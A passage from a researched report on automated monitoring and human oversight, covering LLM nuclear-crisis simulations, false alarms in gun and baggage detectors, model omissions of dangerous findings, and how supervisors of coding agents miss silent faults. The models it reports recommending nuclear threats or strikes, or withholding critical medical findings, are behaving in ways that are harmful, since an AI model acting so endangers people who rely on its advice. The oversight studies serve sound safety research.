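The largest of these studies found the lowest rate of recommending nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer each time for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

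The highest figure comes from a game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Touchent told nine models that their leaders expected them to win and that a nuclear strike would win immediately. Five of the nine launched in most runs in every condition. Language strongly affected some of the others. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Because the prompt made launching the best move, a high rate may show obedience to the game's rules more than willingness to advise a real strike.

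Some findings from earlier studies have held up better than others. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which all the models tested were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. The low agreement in the new benchmark is consistent with that unpredictability, but nuclear use was rare, which shows that escalation isn't inevitable. In another earlier study, models were most aggressive when they played the United States. Jensen and colleagues found the opposite for nuclear threats and use, which the models recommended in 31% of crisis answers for North Korea and only 10% for the United States. The studies offered the models different choices, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they give reason not to assume that models have a fixed bias towards American aggression.

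Most of these experiments test which action a model recommends, not whether it understands the opponent. A model could read an adversary correctly and still recommend a threat. Only Payne scored predictions about opponents, and those opponents were other language models, which may be easier or harder to predict than governments.

Comparisons with people are also scarce. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models could be more aggressive. That study compared decisions rather than the accuracy of assessments, and used models that are now old. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios, so they can't tell whether each expert would answer more consistently than the models did.

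None of these studies shows whether machines read adversaries better or worse than analysts do. In a fair test, both would forecast the same events from the same information before anyone knew the outcome. The test would also need current models, because results apply only to the versions tested.

### Will people believe a machine that disagrees with them?

Even an accurate machine would correct few errors if leaders accepted its output only when it matched their own views. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where this seemed to happen. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, invited strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and others to work through a simulated nuclear crisis in three rounds. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added deepfakes, cyber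 disruption and AI-generated false information, and the third added warnings about points where bias might enter a decision.

Participants tended to accept the AI's output when it matched their expectations and to disregard it when it didn't. One said it "confirmed what we were already thinking". They also showed some of the biases they had come to discuss. For example, before the simulation began, many assumed that any conciliatory signal from an adversary would be insincere.

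A workshop like this can reveal problems that experienced people recognise from their own work and suggest what to test, but it can't show how common selective trust is or how much harm it does. Pogrebna and Paul report neither the number of participants nor any statistics, and much of their evidence is participants' reflections on what real leaders might do. Every group also went through the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third could come from practice as easily as from the warnings. An experiment could measure selective trust by giving groups advice of known accuracy, randomly assigned to support or contradict their initial view.

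Such an experiment would also need to allow for sensible distrust. Someone with strong evidence that an attack isn't coming should doubt a machine that predicts one, especially if the machine is often wrong. Selective trust becomes a bias when people demand more proof for unwelcome advice than its accuracy and the other evidence justify.

Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, argues that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will treat a machine's advice differently from those who hold firmly to a doctrine. If so, the same warning system could restrain one leader and reassure another who had already decided to escalate.

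## What errors do automated monitors make?

How much people should trust a warning depends partly on how often such warnings are true. When targets are rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a machine detects 99% of targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless cases. Its d′ is about 4.7, far above the Norwegian radiologists' 2.8. If it examines a million cases and one in 10,000 contains a target, it finds 99 of the 100 targets and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are true, so its positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) is just under 1%.

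For any watcher, human or machine, let p be the prevalence, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. Then:

positive predictive value = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

The table keeps the hit rate at 99% and changes the other two numbers.

| Prevalence | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
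| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

About half the alarms are true when the false alarm rate equals the prevalence. Improving the hit rate hardly raises that share. If the machine in the example found all 100 targets, still only 1% of its alarms would be true, whereas cutting its false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise the share to 9%. A demonstration can mislead a buyer if targets are more common in the test set than in actual use. If half the test cases contained a target, 99% of the same machine's alarms would be true.

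A machine with so many false alarms can still be useful. Someone who checks only its alarms looks at 1% of the cases and finds 99% of the targets, and a case without an alarm has only about one chance in 990,000 of containing a target. Whether the machine is worth using depends on what responding to a false alarm involves. An inspector can replay a stretch of video in a minute, but a false report of a gun can bring armed police to a school.

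### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches video from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. The company says more than 600 schools use it, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Lawmakers in several American states have proposed bills on weapons detection in schools (Education Week, 2026).

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, say they run the software on more than 7,000 cameras, while the state's inspector general for education puts the number at 9,500. With that many cameras, the false alarm rate per image has to be tiny. If the software examined one image a second from each of 7,000 cameras for eight hours a day, it would process about 200 million images daily, and a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 200 false alarms a day.

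The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's first flags required a police call. A lawsuit against the company counts every alert that did not require a police call as an error, which gives an error rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out, however, that some of the alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

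On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School, was eating crisps outside the school with friends after football practice. The software flagged something in Allen's hand as a possible gun, and Omnilert's staff reviewed the image and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed:

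| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Allen and three other students allege that officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

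The three reviewers had recognised the false alarm within two minutes, but the principal didn't know that. Fifteen people had received the alert, most of them only for information. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal enlarged the video on a phone, and that the inspector general thought zooming in could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The software made the first error, but the design of the notifications and the behaviour of the people who received them led to an armed response to an alert that had already been cancelled.

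It is less clear why the software raised the alarm. The inspector general blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly past his fingers. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. A score like this can be accurate in testing but far too high in use. Suppose engineers test a detector on a set of images, half of which contain a gun, and nine in ten of the images scoring 90% do contain one. The odds of a gun at that score are then 9 to 1. If the same detector is used where one image in 10,000 contains a gun, the odds at that score fall to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. Unless the engineers have corrected the score for prevalence, anyone who reads it as the chance that a student is armed will overestimate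 that chance by a factor of about a thousand.

Omnilert's software has also missed a real gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student and wounded another at Antioch High School in Nashville, whose district had spent about $1 million on the system. District officials said the attacker was too far from the cameras, Musa reported for CNN, while the company's chief executive said the gun wasn't visible. The company has since pointed out that the same camera raised an alert when police officers drew their guns after the shooting, according to WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. That is good evidence that the software was running and could recognise a gun in plain view, but an attacker may not show one to a camera until it is too late.

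One district's detection system did identify six real firearms, according to *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026). The six guns found and the one missed in Nashville are not enough to calculate a hit rate, because nobody knows how many other guns passed the cameras undetected.

### Figures for baggage software and nuclear safeguards

The *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) by CASRA, a Swiss research centre, surveyed ten companies that sell software for finding prohibited items in X-ray images of cabin baggage. The companies that disclosed their results reported detection rates above 80% for almost every type of item and often above 90%, with slightly higher rates for guns than for knives. They reported false alarm rates from almost zero to 10%, with an average below 5%. Airports can also test a detector themselves on weapons they choose.

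Those figures come from the sellers, who didn't use a common set of test items, so CASRA treats them as a rough guide and doesn't rank the products. The figures are also three years old and may understate what current software can do.

Taken at face value, the reported accuracy figures for baggage-screening software still imply many false alarms. Suppose that 20,000 bags pass through an airport in a day and two contain a gun. If the software finds 90% of guns and wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and, on average, 1.8 correct ones. This may be acceptable if a screener can dismiss most false alarms by looking at the object the software has marked. Having to open all 1,000 bags would be far more disruptive.

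According to the survey, the software is more likely to miss a weapon that lies under other objects or at an awkward angle, though this is less of a problem for scanners that take several views or a three-dimensional image. It may raise false alarms over dense objects, or over long, pointed ones such as the metal supports in a bag. Human screeners have some of the same difficulties. The software may perform as well at midnight as at noon, but it will do worse on crowded bags, which qualifies CASRA's opening claim that AI performs constantly because it doesn't tire or get distracted.

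Nuclear safeguards experts have similar concerns. Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, lists "accuracy and false alarms" as problems in both uses of AI examined at an IAEA meeting, checking spent nuclear fuel and reviewing surveillance video. For spent fuel, AI was sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments but not accurate enough to make decisions alone. For video, the group wanted developers to penalise misses in particular. This makes a detector more likely to raise an alarm, so it will usually send inspectors more harmless footage. That is probably the less serious error, since inspectors can replay the footage.

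### Conditions that differ from the training data

A learning system picks up whatever patterns help it get the right answers on its training examples, including patterns that won't hold elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues showed this with software for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained it on images from two American hospital systems, one of which had far more pneumonia than the other. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without from those hospitals, the software rated the sick patient as more likely to have pneumonia about 93% of the time. At a third hospital system, the figure fell to about 82%. The software could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, so it could score well in the first test partly by giving higher ratings to X-rays from the hospital with more pneumonia.

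Software that has learned a misleading pattern will keep using it until someone retrains it, whereas a tired radiologist's performance recovers after a night's sleep. The software's owner may see no sign of the problem, because the test results from the original hospitals still look excellent.

Wi-AI, a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed weapons, looks like a recent example of the same problem. Its maker told Reese of TribLive that it identified weapons in laboratory tests with 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate. The maker also warned that a real school might contain weapons or hiding places that the system hadn't yet learned to recognise. *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania agreed to help train the system, then switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for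 guns.

However, the school could have had this trouble even if the laboratory result had held there. At a false positive rate of 4%, a thousand unarmed students walking in each morning would set off 40 alarms. Without a false positive rate measured at the school, nobody can tell how much of the problem came from unfamiliar conditions and how much from the rarity of guns.

Collecting better training data is hard when the events are rare. Makers of baggage-screening software told CASRA that they need hundreds or thousands of images for each type of weapon. Some therefore paste images of weapons into images of harmless bags, much as threat image projection does for human screeners.

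Nuclear inspectors have fewer examples to train software on. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) explains that few cases of secret nuclear activity are known, some of the images are too sensitive to share, and a state could take many routes to a weapon. Satellite images are plentiful, but experts must label them before software can learn which objects matter. The IAEA's 2025 workshop recommended experimenting with artificial training data while checking that it helps in real conditions. It also recommended that the agency build its own tests for satellite imagery rather than rely on general ones.

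### Hazards nobody asked about

A detector can do its assigned task perfectly and still fail to report something more important. People make similar errors, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a famous experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. In a later study, radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The experimenters had inserted a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla into a scan, and 83% of the radiologists didn't report it.

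*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether AI models make similar omissions. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. Four models received each description with each of three instructions, which asked for all significant findings, a detailed work-up of the nodule, or only the nodule.

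With the open instruction, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. The request for a detailed work-up reduced this sharply:

| Model | All findings | Detailed work-up of the nodule | Nodule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

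Shin calls the difference in what models report under the open and narrow instructions the inattentional gap. Each model had the same description both times and could report the danger when asked openly, so the gap can't come from an inability to recognise the danger.

The last column is weak evidence of a fault, since the models were told to mention nothing else, which ruled out the collapsed lung. Shin replies that instructions cause the human failure too, because people miss a gorilla when told to look for something else. But the radiologists, unlike these models, were free to mention the gorilla. The middle column is more worrying, because a doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule hasn't asked anyone to keep quiet about an emergency, and would expect a human colleague to mention it.

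The effect also appeared with images. Shin made 48 test images by adding a yellow star or a faint disc, in different positions, to 12 pictures of the chest. When asked to count pairs of ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned either object, and the two Claude models mentioned the star about half the time. When asked to describe everything in the image, the four models reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases. Two of the 12 pictures turned out not to be X-rays and two were duplicates, but leaving these out didn't change the direction of the results.

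More advanced models didn't all do better. In a smaller set of 24 medical descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding in at most 9% of its answers to the narrow instructions. GPT-5 reported it in none, but it often ran out of room to answer, which left only 9 usable comparisons for the detailed work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of its answers, and in 96% even when the instructions said that mentioning any other finding would count as a failure. Shin suggests that companies may train their models to give different weight to following instructions and to reporting danger, but the experiment didn't test this.

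Adding a second model largely solved the problem. Shin had GPT-4o mini write the narrow reports, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare each report with the original description and flag anything critical the report had left out. Claude recovered every omitted finding. It also raised false alerts on 3 of 24 descriptions that contained no hidden danger, although none of the three reported a nonexistent emergency. If one scan in 100 contained a hidden danger, that rate would produce about 12 false alerts for every true one.

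These experiments were small and used artificial cases, and the two language models that judged the answers, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested. The rates apply only to the versions tested and may be quite different in a hospital. But the experiments show that a model can score high on its assigned task and still fail to mention a hazard outside it.

Software that can recognise only guns and knives cannot report a chemical or an unfamiliar device. All the products in the baggage survey are designed to detect guns, knives and other sharp objects, but only some cover hand grenades or power banks. A human screener, by contrast, can sometimes say that a bag looks odd without knowing why.

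### Opponents who choose the case

A detection rate of 99% is an average over a set of test cases, and an opponent will look for the 1% that the detector misses. Opponents look for weaknesses in human watchers too, but someone who obtains a copy of a detector can test it thousands of times without alerting anyone. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make image-recognition software misidentify an image.

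In nuclear safeguards, the evidence itself may be false. The IAEA checks states' declarations against satellite images and other public information, and some past investigations of secret nuclear work began with information from outside the agency. Parada and colleagues warn that a state could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide its own activities or to incriminate another state. Doctored images predate AI, and a Swedish state agency once hid a government organisation's headquarters in aerial photographs by editing trees and fields over the buildings.

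Parada and colleagues expect AI to help detect forgeries as well, since software can learn to recognise signs of manipulation. They don't measure how well either the forgeries or the checks work. Results from ordinary test images can't show how well a check works against forgers, because a forger can keep changing an image until it passes.

### One fault at every site

Copies of the same software have the same blind spots, whereas people's lapses are fairly scattered. One screener daydreams while a colleague at the next lane is alert, and in the Boston mammography study all six laboratory readers found nearly half of the cancers missed in the clinic. If a hundred airports install a detector that can't recognise a certain weapon at a certain angle, an attacker who discovers this at one airport can expect to exploit it at the other ninety-nine.

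The largest recent example came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that watches computers for signs of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world on the same day. A lapse by a single security analyst could not have caused disruption on that scale. The crash was obvious, but an update that only stopped the software from recognising one kind of attack might have gone unnoticed for months.

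A silent fault can occur in every case. In Shin's results, GPT-4o left out the star in every image when it was counting ribs, so running it again with the same instruction, or at another hospital, probably would not have helped.

Human errors aren't always independent either, as the shared presumption about Iraqi weapons showed. Once someone discovers a shared software fault, a single correction can fix every copy, whereas retraining every screener takes months. But the fault can be hard to discover. When people's lapses are scattered, one watcher often catches what another missed, and their disagreement reveals the error. Identical machines that all miss the same thing don't disagree, so the fault may stay hidden until a person or a different kind of machine checks the same cases.

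## What happens when a person has to supervise the machine?

Organisations that automate monitoring usually keep a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this leaves people with the kind of watching they do worst and takes away the practice they need to step in. The paper is about chemical plants and similar industries, with a few examples from aircraft, but researchers still start from it when they study people who supervise machines.

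In Bainbridge's account, the designer considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which usually means watching the equipment and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's research, says that nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log of the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has little basis for judging which of its decisions to reject.

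Taking over is also hard because manual skills fade without use, as does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. The operator also has to know what the process has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a person responding to an alarm may have only seconds. The equipment is already malfunctioning by then, so controlling it takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

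The half-hour limit is too strict as a general rule, since radiologists and many airport screeners perform well for longer. But they judge every image themselves, whereas someone supervising a good machine has less to do and less reason to look closely. Bainbridge relied mostly on industrial experience and earlier studies, and researchers have since tested the main steps of her argument separately.

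### Checking a reliable machine too little

Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it is usually right. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it with people who did simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They had to notice when the system failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing failures. But when people had no other task, they were good at noticing failures whether reliability varied or not.

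Complacency therefore seems to depend heavily on how people divide their attention. Someone with three tasks will tend to neglect the one that a machine appears to be doing well, which is sensible as long as the machine works.

The automation in that experiment failed repeatedly, whereas an operator of good equipment may see only one failure in years. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman therefore tested whether people would notice a single failure in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss it when it came in the last ten minutes rather than the first ten, and when they were doing several tasks at once. Each person had only one failure to catch or miss, so the experiment measured the size of these effects only roughly.

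On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 miles an hour, the car was then more than 100 metres from her. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it finally determined that a crash was imminent, Uber's design prevented emergency braking and relied on the operator to intervene.

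The operator had been supervising the car for about 19 minutes and was looking down towards a phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Investigators ruled out fatigue and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

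One crash can't show how much complacency contributed, because drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too. Uber had also removed other protections. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and had gone from two operators per car to one, which left that person as the last safeguard. The company had a policy of spot-checking video of its operators, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that Uber couldn't give investigators records of whether or when it had checked for phone use.

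Aviation may soon face a similar choice. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026) describes plans for airliners with a single pilot, who would supervise the automation from take-off to landing with no colleague to cross-check their work. According to the review, long, uneventful stretches could lead the pilot to disengage, and the pilot may not notice this happening.

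### Following a machine that is wrong

People also make mistakes when they are paying attention. Automation bias means trusting a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

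| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study didn't include readings without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

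An older British study did include unaided readers. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 experts 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, along with the output of software that marked suspicious areas. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed or marked in the wrong place. Another 19 experts read the same mammograms without the software and found more of the cancers. The gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly, which suggests that the readers using it took the absence of a mark as evidence of healthy tissue.

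*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) gathers similar results from other parts of medicine. Trainee doctors read 57% of heart recordings correctly on their own, but only 48% with software that researchers had manipulated to give wrong answers. In a large experiment with written cases, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Explaining the AI's reasoning hardly helped, as biased advice still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points.

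These experiments measure the harm bad advice does when clinicians receive it, and the researchers made bad advice far more common than it should be in a hospital. The experiments can't show whether clinicians would be better off without the software, because that also depends on how often the software is wrong.

Asking people how they would respond to a machine is a poor way to predict what they will do. Stein describes pilots who had said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did when they faced one in a simulator.

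In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system had classified them as threats. Three people died. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to training that put too little emphasis on independently checking the automated classification, and to unwarranted trust in it. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the crew disregarded correct computer data that showed the airliner climbing. Just telling crews to trust their computers more, or less, would therefore prevent one kind of disaster and make the other more likely.

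### Ignoring a machine that is right

People also learn to disregard a machine that raises too many false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021) describes an experiment in which 122 airport screeners used simulated software that marked possible explosives in X-ray images. The researchers varied how well the software distinguished explosives from harmless objects and what share of its alarms were true.

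In one condition, the software raised a false alarm on 20% of harmless bags, and only 30% of its alarms were true. The screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bombs that were hard to recognise, which were the ones they most needed help with. The software helped little when screeners could already find a target easily.

Doubting an alarm is reasonable when seven in ten are false. The screeners could inspect each marked area themselves, which works when a bomb is easy to recognise. When it isn't, they see nothing wrong, and the software's many false alarms give them a reason to trust their own judgement. At a real checkpoint, an even smaller share of alarms would be true because real bombs are so rare.

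Software can also draw attention to the wrong place. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 112 screeners, 99 of whom were included in the analysis. Each examined 534 images, some containing a bomb, gun or knife. The software searched only for explosives and correctly marked 48 of the 64 bombs. It also raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group of screeners, all 32 were on harmless bags. For another, all were on bags with a gun or knife, but the red frame marked a different part of the bag. The third group had 16 of each.

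The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher among screeners whose software sometimes misplaced the frame. At most half of the knife images had a misplaced frame, so the increase on those images was probably larger. Guns are easier to recognise, and their miss rate rose less. In all three groups, screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, more than the software did, so they weren't simply following its marks. They also recognised most of the wrong alarms as wrong. Some screeners may have missed knives because they stopped searching the bag after dismissing the marked object.

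The result matters for automation that covers only part of a job, because an explosives detector can work as designed and still make a screener worse at finding knives. The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, since a quarter of its images contained a target and people search less thoroughly when targets are rare, as they are in real screening. It may overstate the problem in another, because newer scanners raise fewer false alarms.

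### Losing the skill to do without the machine

Most of the evidence for Bainbridge's warning about lost skill has long come from pilots. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises several studies. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they could fly a precise approach by hand. In simulators, pilots who routinely relied on automation kept their control skills fairly well but lost more of the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and what comes next, which are the skills a supervisor mostly needs.

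The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

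The results suggest that doctors who got used to the AI's help became worse without it, but the study was observational, and other things may have changed when the AI arrived. Gan and Gan note that the study can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the patients. Critics also pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

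The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in about 25% of those patients, also below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced. If the AI helps at all, this suggests that either the doctors' own performance had fallen even when they had help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A change of habit, such as scanning the screen less actively while waiting for the software to mark something, could happen faster and might be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI, then test them all unaided on the same recorded cases.

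Gan and Gan also offer an economic explanation for how skill can be lost without anyone being careless. In their mathematical model, an organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find errors without an automated checker. When the checker improves, each extra hour of human practice prevents fewer errors, so the organisation pays for less practice. In one numerical example, the organisation with the best checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first breaks down. With a worse checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75%.

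These percentages come from assumptions, not from a real workplace, but the mechanism is plausible and makes Bainbridge's point about training more precise. The organisation in the example deliberately neglects practice to minimise its expected costs. The model also shows why retraining after a breakdown isn't enough. If staff lose a tenth of their ability each month and new training takes four months to have any effect, the organisation must start with about 37% more ability than it needs, because ability shrinks by a tenth three times before the training takes effect.

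### Overseeing AI agents

The newest supervisors are people who use AI agents, software that carries out long tasks by itself. A programming agent, for example, can plan a change, edit files, run the code and correct its own errors. Many agents stop to ask the user for permission before taking actions that could do damage.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to act. According to usage data the company published a month earlier, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong.

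None of these figures measures how often users miss mistakes. If nearly every request is harmless, even a careful person will approve nearly all of them. Experienced users may interrupt more often because they are better at spotting trouble, or because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. To measure misses, researchers need cases where they know the agent has made a mistake.

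There are good reasons to expect human supervisors to miss many errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, especially while trying to get a job done. Repeated requests cause approval fatigue, and people stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan to describe what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is a position paper that draws on other people's research, so it doesn't measure how often these shortcuts fail.

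Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a test in two, and had a silent fault in two, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

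People fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a result, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each person's checking had got:

| What the person did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's particular risks | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
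| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two faults in a different way. The table shows that most of them tried to check, but often in ways that couldn't have revealed the fault, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. To catch the billing fault, they had to think of testing a charge followed by an equal refund, or read the code closely. Some people had the evidence on the screen and misread it.

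People were usually confident in the code even when they had missed a fault, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 such cases. Those who fixed a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Part of that difference is the time it takes to make a correction, so it doesn't prove that slower checking finds more faults.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need the skills of the job they supervise, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

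A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a single success can be enough to make people complacent again, but the second figure comes from only six people, so the effect may be much weaker than it looks.

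The tasks were short and nothing depended on them, and one participant said they would check more if the stakes were higher. But the experiment probably overstates how well people would oversee a good agent, because two thirds of this agent's answers were faulty and people had good reason to be suspicious. A good agent makes mistakes far less often, and both complacency and the low-prevalence effect would then make each mistake easier to miss. People fixed between 8% and 75% of faults depending on the task, so the average of 39% is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

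### What helps supervisors?

Training can reduce automation bias. Stein reports that in aviation, deliberately exposing people to automation failures works better than warning them that failures are possible, though neither removes the bias. People also make fewer errors when they feel personally accountable for the outcome, but having to follow a procedure doesn't have the same effect. Adding a colleague may not help much, because each person can assume that someone else has checked. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag.

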